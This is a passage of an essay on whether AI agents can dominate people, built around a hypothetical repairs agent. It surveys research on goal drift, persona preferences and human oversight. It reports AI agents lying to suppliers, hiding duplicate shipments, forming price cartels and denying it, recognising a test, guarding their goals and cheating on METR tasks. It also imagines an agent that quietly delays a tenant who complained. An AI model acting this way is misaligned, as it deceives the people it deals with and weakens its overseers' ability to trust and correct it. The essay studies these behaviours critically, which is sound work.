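If the agent has a lasting goal of keeping the year's repair bill under £20,000, in November, when the money is nearly gone, it will turn down requests it would have approved in May. This can be bad for every tenant in the building, even though the agent isn't singling anyone out. Helen has a reason to ask early but no reason to flatter the agent, because her standing with it doesn't affect what she gets.

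A policy towards Helen is different because it gives her a reason to stay on the agent's good side. If the agent gives her the latest appointments because she once threatened to go to the council, she might thank it warmly for a bad repair, keep quiet about the mould, or hesitate to contact the council. Republicans notice these habits in people who live under a master, and the habits affect basic choices, since Helen is now careful about what she says and to whom. She has reason to be careful even if the agent never retaliates, as long as it has her history, sets the order of repairs, and answers to nobody who would stop it.

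If the landlord told the agent to punish complainers, the policy is the landlord's. The case is harder if the agent arrives at the policy alone. The firm could test for this by giving two copies of the agent the same boiler request and removing the council episode from one copy's memory. If the copy that remembers the episode regularly makes Helen wait longer, the agent has a policy towards her, whether or not any note states it. This test is much easier to run on software than on a human manager, whose memory of a quarrel can't be removed for an experiment.

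### The master who forgets

An agent can dominate people without remembering them. Imagine a slaveholder who loses his memory every night. Each morning his steward shows him the deeds, and he learns again that he owns forty people and may do as he likes with them. He can't hold a grudge or reward flattery from the day before, but his slaves are no freer, because he has the same legal power over them every day. Pettit requires that a dominator be aware of his power. The steward keeps the slaveholder aware of his, and the description of its tools does the same for an AI agent.

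Memory is therefore not necessary for domination, and it doesn't seem to be necessary for agency either. Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven basic capacities of agents, including representing the world, pursuing goals and learning from feedback. It places episodic memory, the recall of particular past events, among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents.

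A forgetful agent's lasting power comes from its job. It has power over Helen as long as the firm sends her requests to it and moving house would be worse for her than putting up with the agent.

The slaveholder keeps the same temper from day to day, so his slaves face one will throughout, but an agent's preferences may change. If every session is a separate agent, a possibility that Goldstein and Levinstein raise, Helen is more like a slave who is sold to a new owner every night. He always has a master, but only the arrangement that passes him from owner to owner lasts. For Helen, that arrangement is the firm's decision to keep filling the post.

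If an agent has memory, it is clearer that the same agent holds power over someone the whole time, and its threats can work. An agent can't credibly threaten to put Helen at the bottom of next month's list if it will have forgotten her by tonight, but it can if it leaves itself a note. Memory also lets an agent pursue aims that take longer than a session. Suppose the agent wants Helen out so that the landlord can raise the rent. It could manage this through a year of slow repairs, each with a decent excuse. An agent without memory could still do terrible things in a day, but it couldn't deliberately wear someone down over months.

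### Do agents stick to their goals?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal under pressure. Each agent managed a share portfolio for a fictional firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No share served both goals. News stories and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers measured goal drift, the tendency to depart from the original goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

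When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models, all from 2024, drifted a good deal from it. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. But an agent can pass this test by repeating its last move, because the right move never changes.

A second experiment was a better test of purpose. The agent had to chase profits for a while as a means of cutting emissions, notice when it had made enough money, and switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after sixteen quarters of chasing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after sixty-four quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, though in the hardest condition it was slightly slow to sell its old shares. Arike and colleagues suspect that agents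 that fail are copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When they replaced those actions with random strings, drift increased, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

They also advised against using their set-up to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, which reran the simulation with newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over thirty quarters of pressure, only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

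The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from the original goal, with GPT-4o mini's messages still in the context window. Several models that had previously kept to the goal now continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it. Similarly, if an agent reads its predecessor's notes every morning, one bad week could affect its behavior in the following weeks, even if the official goal is still at the top of the file.

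In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal halfway through. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched. Operators would expect to change an agent's goal by changing its instructions, but here the agent's history sometimes had more influence. This is a small sign of how a goal might persist after the person who set it is gone. It could equally be that the models were copying their past actions, as Arike and colleagues describe.

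Menon and colleagues also put agents in charge of a simulated hospital queue and told them to see insured patients before uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a one-in-five chance of dying at every step, and messages from the hospital urged the agent to prioritize by medical need. Most of the newer models followed their original instructions, with only occasional lapses. Developers usually want this consistency, but here it meant that pleas about medical need would not persuade the agent to see uninsured patients sooner.

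These experiments all take place within one continuous run. Across many sessions, an agent can lose a goal in more than one way. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, where the goal is missing from later contexts, from binding drift, where the goal is still present but the model no longer connects it with the right object. The repairs agent might forget that it should put families with small children first, or remember this but apply it to the wrong flat. It could also apply a policy to the wrong person, so that Helen's neighbour waits longer because of something Helen did.

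### A year in charge of a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a longer test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent started with $500, paid $2 a day for the machine, and had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. The model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it had a scratchpad and two databases for notes. Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

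Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But every model failed in some runs. Often an agent concluded too early that a delivery had arrived, did not stock the machine, and never recovered. In one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

The notes didn't help much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad but never read them back. The size of the context window wasn't the main problem either. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with the larger ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for about fifty days after its window had filled up. These agents had somewhere to keep a memory but didn't use it well, and the same may be true of products that advertise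 one.

In 2026, the best models kept working at a steady rate for a full simulated year, whereas in 2025 even the best eventually stopped selling, on average. The 2026 results come from *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the test that Andon Labs built to replace the original. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds, but the agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Each run lasts 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, GPT-6 Sol $14,428 and Grok 4.7 $10,537. Grok 4.3, an earlier model in the same family as Grok 4.7, scored $35. These figures can't be compared with those of 2025 because the scoring and rules changed.

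Researchers have since built other tests with the same design. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several, including ones where agents run a supermarket or a group of online shops. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent instead draws floor plans of fifty flats from photographs, one after another, and uses a notepad to carry insights from each flat to the next.

A good score on these tests shows that an agent can pursue a goal for a long time, but the agent may behave differently in a real shop. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a set-up. It ordered in small quantities, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

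### Do agents hold grudges?

None of these tests measures whether an agent treats someone worse because of what that person did earlier. The vending machine tests come closest, because the agent deals with simulated suppliers, customers and rivals over many months.

In one of the 2025 runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods arrived after Haiku had checked for them, and it didn't check again. It emailed the supplier every day, shortening its notice of legal action from thirty days to one second, and demanded more than $30,000 for an order worth $272.50. Haiku persistently pursued one person for something he hadn't done. The emails achieved nothing, and Haiku's business went broke. The supplier could ignore Haiku, but a tenant who relied on it for heating would have been in a worse position.

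The newer models are more capable and often less honest. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers, refused most refunds, and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. A written policy can guide an agent long after the reasoning behind it has left the context window, so this is good evidence that agents now use memory to decide how they will treat people. But Grok's policy covered a type of situation, so it gave no particular supplier a reason to try to please Grok.

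Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a version of the test in which several agents compete at one location. In its account, Claude Opus 4.6 steered rivals towards expensive suppliers, denied it several simulated months later, and sold sweets at a markup to rivals who were desperate for stock. The rivals suffered because they were competitors, and nothing in the account suggests that being nice would have earned them better treatment. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. A habit that recurs in separate games probably comes from the model's training and would appear even without memory.

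### Who sets the goal, and who can delete the memory?

In every one of these experiments, a person wrote the goal. The system prompt for Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent that only its bank balance counts, so an agent that cheats suppliers is pursuing the goal its operator set, in a way the operator may not have wanted. Arike and colleagues say they studied goals that come from a prompt, and that goals a model might acquire in training remain to be investigated. Chai and Railton similarly observe that people mostly specify the goals of today's systems, while the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

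But this freedom includes adopting a policy towards a person. The firm tells the repairs agent to keep costs down. The agent works out that tenants who complain cost more, and that tenants who wait long enough sometimes fix things themselves or leave. Nobody chose the resulting treatment of Helen, and no single step need look wrong. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to catch in real time because it builds up from actions that each seem plausible where they occur.

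The firm can read the agent's memory, an advantage it doesn't have with a human manager. But the agent can usually change its memory. Backlund and Petersson gave their agents tools to read, write and delete notes, so a reviewer who relies on the files should also keep a log of the changes.

Helen is in a worse position than either. ChatGPT users can view and delete the facts it has saved about them, but only the account holder has that control, and in Helen's case that is the letting agency. She has to rely on data protection law. In Britain and the European Union, she can ask the firm for the personal data it holds about her, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. The firm normally has a month to answer, so a request might correct a false record but won't get the boiler fixed this week. She also has to suspect that there is a note before she would think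 to ask.

Erasing a record may not erase its effects. In the design by Park and colleagues, the conclusion that Helen is a difficult tenant is stored separately from the complaint that prompted it. Pointers link the two entries, but someone would have to follow them. A model can also have information about people that was never in its notes. Claude Fable 5.2's information about the vending-machine paper, for example, seems to have come from its training data. If a newspaper had covered Helen's fight with an earlier landlord, a model might have learned about it in training, and emptying the letting agency's files would not remove that information.

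## Do AI models keep the same preferences in every role?

Helen's letting agency might use the same model as her bank and her doctor's surgery, each with its own instructions. If the model puts people who complain at the back of the queue in every role, Helen can't escape this by moving house. If the preference comes from the letting agency's instructions, it affects her only as the agency's tenant.

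### One model, many characters

Language models can play many characters because developers first train them to predict the next word in documents by millions of people with conflicting views. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) recreated this on a small scale with an invented encyclopedia that had three types of author. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles had a single author, and none was labeled with its author's type. Andreas trained a small language model on these articles and had it write new ones. About a third of them matched each type of author.

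The model contradicted itself between articles, but within an article it tended to keep to one author's beliefs. Andreas could also use the model's internal state halfway through an article to predict, with 98 per cent accuracy, which type of author it was imitating. When he set that state to the average for the first type, the model wrote what that type believed 89 per cent of the time. He concluded that the beliefs belong to the authors such a model simulates, not to the model as a whole.

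Unlike Andreas's model, modern chatbots get further training after the first stage to play one default character, usually a helpful assistant. If a model plays this character nearly all the time, the character's preferences may effectively be the model's own. But *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which links the default character to one direction in a model's internal activity, describes the model's position along that direction as "somewhat fragile". Users can push a model out of character with deliberate prompts, and it can also drift in some ordinary conversations.

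If the letting agency's AI has a will, that will could belong to the model, the persona or the single running copy. The model is the set of trained weights, which is the same at the letting agency and the bank. The persona is the character those weights produce under the agency's instructions, and it lasts as long as the agency keeps those instructions. The running copy, which Goldstein and Levinstein suggest may be an agent in its own right, handles Helen's message this morning and ends with the session. Helen would meet the same will at the bank only if it belonged to the model.

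### The capricious tyrant

An AI system may not need stable preferences to dominate people. A tyrant whose wishes change from day to day dominates his subjects at least as much as one who always wants the same things, and they may well fear him more because they can't predict what will please him. It is hard to see why changing preferences would prevent an AI system from doing the same.

The objection is right that a master's wishes can change, but it assumes that they all belong to one master. A tyrant remembers the pardon he granted and can revoke it. All his whims draw on the same army and treasury, and he usually has some constant wants, such as staying on the throne. If a playwright instead gave an actor a new part every morning, and the palace guards carried out whatever the character commanded, the orders would change as often as the tyrant's. But flattering the actor would be pointless,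 since tomorrow's orders would depend on the playwright. If the actor drew his parts from a hat, flattering anyone would be pointless, and the orders would be more like bad weather than the wishes of a master.

A model whose preferences change completely with its instructions is acting on the operator's preferences, not its own. The operator may well dominate people, but the model doesn't. If a model's preferences flip when the same options are listed in a different order, its choices are more like random draws.

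An AI system could dominate someone even if its preferences changed from role to role. A persona that ran Helen's repairs for five years under the same instructions might have a steady will in that job, whatever the same model wanted when it worked for the bank. Stability across roles matters only for whether that will belongs to the model or just the persona, and for how many people are subject to it.

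Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that we should hope for agents with coherent preferences, because you can't trust or cooperate with an agent if its choice in one situation doesn't tell you what it would choose in a similar one. Republicans should have mixed feelings about this. Helen would find a coherent repairs agent easier to deal with, because she could learn what it wants. But a slave can also learn what his master wants and still be dominated, and the more coherent the agent is, the stronger the case that it has a will she has to take into account.

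### How to measure a preference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a method in *Utility Engineering* that many later researchers have adopted. They show a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, ask which it would prefer, and allow only a one-letter answer. They usually ask each question ten times and swap the order of the options, because a model might favour whichever comes first. This gives a probability for each pair, such as choosing one outcome over the other 80 per cent of the time.

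They then look for one scale of value that would explain all the probabilities. In the random-utility model they use, each outcome has an average utility, μ, and its utility on a given occasion varies around that average along a bell curve with variance σ². The chance of preferring x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit the model's answers. A good fit means the answers are consistent with a single ranking. If the model reliably prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no ranking can fit.

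Suppose the repairs agent has one plumber and must choose between a patient tenant and one who has complained. Sending the plumber to the patient tenant has an average utility of 1, sending him to the complainer has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 1. The difference is 1 and the square root of the summed variances is about 1.41, so the formula gives a probability of Φ(0.71), or about 76 per cent, that the agent chooses the patient tenant.

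Now suppose the operator tells the same model to act as a tenants' champion, and the two averages swap. The chance of choosing the patient tenant falls to 24 per cent. The model's preference is clear and equally strong in both roles, but it favours a different tenant in each.

A simple score can extend this to a whole list of options by measuring the share of pairs for which the model favours the same option under both personas. Four tenants make six pairs. If the second persona swaps only the top two tenants, five of the six pairs stay in the same order, so the score is 83 per cent. If it reverses the whole ranking, the score is zero. Two personas with unrelated rankings would score about 50 per cent by chance. A shift from 51 to 49 per cent lowers the score as much as one from 99 to 1, so a careful tester would leave out near-ties.

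### Do a model's choices fit together?

A model must have consistent preferences within one role before it can keep them in another. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models choices among 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1 per cent. A single scale of value also fitted the answers better in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest value on that scale more than 60 per cent of the time.

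Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept nearly the same rankings when the questions were translated into six other languages, contained typing errors, had relabelled options or came after a long stretch of programming work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and these correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

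The researchers did not ask the model to play someone else in any of these checks. Elsewhere in their work, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as each of a set of American politicians, so that they could compare the models' politics with the politicians'. This method makes sense only if a model's choices change with the character it plays.

Larger models also rated futures lower when their own preferences had reversed in them. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the models actively resist such changes. Other researchers have found models acting to protect their present goals, behaviour that Boddy and Joseph list as "goal-guarding".

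### When a model can decline to choose

*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a fifth point meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

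Many other models also avoid choosing if they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended. On questions about their stated preferences, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. A test that doesn't allow such answers can make indifference look like a firm ranking.

A neutral answer isn't conclusive either. GPT-4o might have learned in training that it shouldn't rank lives by nationality, yet still lean one way when it has to choose. Gatekeepers often do have to choose. A repairs agent with one plumber and two leaks must decide which tenant waits. If it is indifferent, something trivial will determine the order, such as whose message came first in the file. The tenant who waits is unlucky, but nobody has imposed their will on her. If the agent has a slight lean that shows only when it must choose, the same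 tenant may lose most of the close cases.

Ajayi and colleagues tested coherence in another way. They wrote six variations on each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, making ladders of seven steps from worst to best. A ladder about free speech, for example, might run from a country that jails its critics to one that fully protects them. Models compared each step with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers a fairly free country to some other outcome, it should prefer a freer country to that outcome at least as often. For each ladder and outcome, a model passed only if its preference for the steps never weakened from worst to best.

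On average, the sixteen set-ups that Ajayi and colleagues tested passed on 59.5 per cent of comparisons. The best was Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, at 80.1 per cent. The models understood the ladders. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

A version of GLM-4.5 that had been through only the first stage of training had the lowest score, 10.1 per cent, while the fully trained version scored 79.5 per cent. This fits the idea that coherent preferences come with the default character, though the researchers had to question the partly trained version differently. Model size mattered less, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini with or without reasoning. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, including the smallest, which went from 25.3 to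 58.2 per cent, but lowered the score of the fully trained GLM-4.5.

The test is strict, since a dip from choosing an option 50 per cent of the time to 48 per cent counts as a failure. The models' choices did usually follow the ladder upwards, and few human letting agents could rank their tenants with perfect consistency. So these results don't rule out a will, but they suggest that it would be least settled on the subjects republicans care about most. The models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, with pass rates of around 40 per cent, and most consistent about life and species, where the pass rate was 68 per cent without reasoning and 89 per cent with it. Ajayi and colleagues think this may be because the text that models learn from contains more disagreement about freedom and religion.

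### What changes with the character

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured the preferences of Google's Gemma-3-27B under seven personas. They offered it pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had it choose which to complete. One persona was the default assistant, with no special prompt. The prompts for the other six described a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian, a strategist obsessed with power, a cruel man who enjoys suffering, and Aura, an AI that believes it has an inner life.

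The model's choices matched the character it was playing. As the mathematician, it liked physics problems and disliked writing stories. As the slacker, it liked being asked whether sharks are mammals. The strategist's prompt expressed contempt for servile work, and in that role the model ranked planning a healthy diet among its least favourite tasks.

Gilg and colleagues report how closely the rankings of two personas match as a correlation, r, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. If the utilities roughly follow bell curves, a correlation translates into the share of pairs that keep their direction by the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π. Applying it to their figures gives approximate scores:

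| Personas compared | Correlation | Pairs that keep their direction |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt, and "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.975 | 93% |
| Mathematician and strategist | 0.51 | 67% |
| Default assistant and cruel man | −0.146 | 45% |
| Slacker and cruel man | −0.27 | 41% |

Of the seven personas, the mathematician and the strategist have the most similar preferences, but they still disagree on a third of the pairs. The cruel man's preferences are less similar to the default assistant's than two unrelated rankings would be to each other.

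The experiment's design partly explains these low scores. The researchers began with fifteen prompted personas, grouped them by how similar their preferences were, and took one from each group to get a varied set. Each prompt also stated what the character liked and hated. In the original fifteen, only the cruel man's preferences ran against those of the default assistant. An ordinary job description, such as "You handle repairs for a letting agency", doesn't specify what to like, so the model might keep more of the assistant's preferences.

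The model seems to use one internal measure of how good a task is across personas, although each persona rates tasks differently. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict what the default assistant would choose. The same probe predicted the cruel man's choices better than chance, with a correlation of 0.243, even though his preferences were opposed to the assistant's. By strengthening the probe's signal on one task and weakening it on the other, the researchers could raise the chance that the model picked a given task from about 5 to about 95 per cent, averaged over six personas.

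Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that all the personas shared, which is some evidence against the view that personas are masks worn by a single underlying agent. But the evidence comes mainly from one fairly small model, and steering failed on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. On that model, a probe trained on the default assistant also gave essentially no information about a persona that researchers had trained, rather than prompted, to be sadistic. Gilg and colleagues think a persona is more likely than a model to have interests that could matter morally, if either does, because having interests seems to require broadly consistent preferences. The same reasoning suggests that a persona is also more likely to have a will.

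Khan and colleagues tested more ordinary roles in a task much closer to gatekeeping. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs so that each pair differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Five leading models then judged the letters in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers expected the role not to affect what counts as a good letter, but it significantly shifted the models' judgements for three of the six cultural contrasts. Asking for a reason before the rating also changed the results for three contrasts, so changing the role was not especially disruptive.

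A prompt also doesn't reliably give a model the preferences the operator intends. Khan and colleagues told models to answer survey questions as people from each of fifteen countries. On average, the gap between the models' answers and real people's answers was about six times the gap between people in different countries. A better prompt reduced it to about twice that gap. Because models often play their assigned roles inaccurately, some of the preferences Helen encounters at the letting agency may be neither what the agency wants nor lasting preferences of the model.

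Training can change a model's preferences more deeply than a prompt can. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained models to favour either feeling or thinking on a personality questionnaire. The models kept the new preference without any prompt, and 22 of their 24 scores on ability tests moved by less than 1.2 percentage points. A developer can therefore change what the default character prefers with little effect on its skills. Any preference the character carries from the bank to the letting agency would then depend partly on the developer's choices.

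### Do models act on the preferences they report?

The agent's answers to a questionnaire matter to Helen only if they predict what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general preferences that models state with their choices in particular cases, such as picking between two medical treatment programmes when the description of one changes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) argues that these cases were still hypothetical, so the models had no reason to think that their answers would affect anything. Its own experiments test which of two real-world tasks models choose.

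Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' utilities became more alike as the models grew more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If two providers' models have similar preferences, someone who switches providers to escape one model's control gains very little, even though the new model is a separate agent.

Other evidence suggests that a model's choices in a test may be a poor guide to its behavior in longer work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that its well-fitted preference rankings did not translate into incentives. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models express in short and long answers. An agent that handles repairs writes long messages and makes plans, so its preferences in that work might not match its one-letter answers in a test.

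Anthropic has begun to report tests of revealed preferences in its system cards, the documents that describe a model at its release. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. A test of the default character can show a developer what the model picks when nobody has given it a job, but Helen deals with the character that the letting agency wrote. To find out which preferences come from the model, a tester could give it the roles of repairs manager, benefits adviser and bank clerk, have it choose between the same people in each role, and count how many choices stay the same.

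## How much do AI agents do before a person checks?

If the repairs agent has a policy of making Helen wait, it can follow that policy only until somebody stops it. A manager at the letting agency, which operates the agent, could review its decision and change it. If Helen has a right to contest the decision, she could have someone reconsider it. The developer that trained the model could also stop the agent by no longer supplying the model.

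### Whom does each check protect?

If the manager reads every decision before it takes effect and reverses the ones he disagrees with, the agent is under a reliable outside check and no longer has uncontrolled power over Helen. But the manager does, if he can treat her requests as he pleases. She is then like a slave whose overseer must clear every order with the owner. The overseer can no longer act on a grudge, but the owner can, so the slave now has to study the owner's moods.

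Even if the operator's review works perfectly, it may therefore leave Helen no freer than before unless something also checks the manager. On Pettit's account, Helen would need some control over what the manager does, perhaps through a tenants' committee that can overrule him. On Lovett's account, it would be enough if everyone knew the rule, such as a two-day limit for fixing broken heating, and a tribunal reliably enforced it.

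A right to contest decisions can protect Helen even if the manager reviews nothing. If she can appeal any decision to an independent person with the power to change it, without much trouble or expense, then neither the agent nor the manager can treat her as they like. Some laws give people this kind of right over decisions about jobs and credit. But like the right to see one's data, it helps only people who suspect that something is wrong. A tenant who always gets the last appointment, for example, may never learn that her neighbours had earlier ones.

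The developer's power to withdraw the model is the least targeted of these checks. Using it would end the agent's policy towards Helen, but also everything useful the model does for other tenants. The manager could switch to another company's model the same afternoon and carry on as before.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much the operator reviews depends largely on how it sets the agent up. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever asks the agent to do something, so here it is the manager and not Helen. They describe five levels, and name each one after the role that the user plays. (Their "operator" is a person at the controls, not the company that puts an agent to work.)

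| Level | User's role | How the repairs agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager decides who gets the plumber and asks the agent to draft the emails. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The manager and the agent share out the requests, and he can take over any of them. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the week's repairs and asks for the manager's views, but he can change the plan only by telling the agent what he wants. |
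| 4 | Approver | The agent runs the repairs and contacts the manager only when it is stuck or needs his sign-off, for example on a job over £500. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent runs everything. The manager can read the log and switch the agent off. |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that this choice is separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can ask before every step, and a crude one can run alone if its job is simple enough. If so, better models won't by themselves remove the manager from the process. Somebody has to decide to move the agent from level 3 to level 5, and could move it back.

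The scale has two limits as a measure of domination. It leaves out tenants, so Helen could be equally subject to someone's whims at level 1 and at level 5. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI, so an agent at level 4 might get all its approvals from a second agent, with no person reviewing anything.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for companies that build their own agents, and traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

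Reading an agent's code is another way to find out how much it consults people. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores agents on impact, meaning what they can do and where, and on oversight, which includes whether they consult a person and whether anyone can see what they did. The researchers tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source toolkit. In AutoGen, one setting determines whether an agent waits for a person, and it can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Even on "always", an agent may carry on after a delay if its developer gave it an automatic reply.

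Seven of the ten applications fell in the highest band for autonomy on this point because their agents never consulted the user after starting. One consulted the user only about when to stop, and two always consulted the user. All ten kept at least a log that a person could check afterwards. The sample is small, and people use these applications mainly to build other software.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is compatible with the AutoGen result, because a user may still be able to interrupt an agent that never asks. At Feng and colleagues' fifth level, the user can intervene only by shutting the agent off.

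### How often do people step in?

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the models that other companies' software uses through Anthropic's API.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, though it adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks.

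Anthropic argues that people can oversee AI agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Republican theorists can accept this, because the prospect of disgrace can keep a rich man from bullying his neighbours even if nobody ever disgraces him. Similarly, a manager who would reliably notice and reverse an agent's bad decisions checks the agent even on days when he reverses none. But he may not notice them. A programmer sees whether the program runs and usually suffers if it doesn't, while the manager doesn't live with Helen's leak.

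People also approve most of what agents ask to do. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an approval rate of 93 per cent. That rate alone doesn't show rubber-stamping, though it is often taken as a sign of it. If 7 per cent of the requests were bad, a perfectly careful user would approve the other 93 per cent, and someone who hardly read the requests might approve just as many. An operator could tell the two apart by adding requests it knows to be bad and counting how many the reviewer catches.

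Anthropic classified nearly a million tool calls made through its API. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as editing a file or sending a message. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. That is an upper bound, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones.

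Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer, so a message telling Helen that nobody is coming this week would count. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. We can therefore learn little from the averages about letting agencies, which may review far more or far less than programmers do.

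Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of pauses), while 11 per cent were to get approval before an action. Anthropic counts these pauses as a kind of oversight, but the agent decides when to ask, so they are not an outside check. In the same way, a slaveholder who consults his slaves whenever he feels unsure is still their master. The pauses help to control the agent only if it asks someone who can say no and who would also find out about the times it didn't ask.

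### How long do people leave agents alone?

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Discussions of autonomy often use much larger figures from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

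A METR (2026) note on the method's limits gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The uncertainty has grown since then. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these three figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable.

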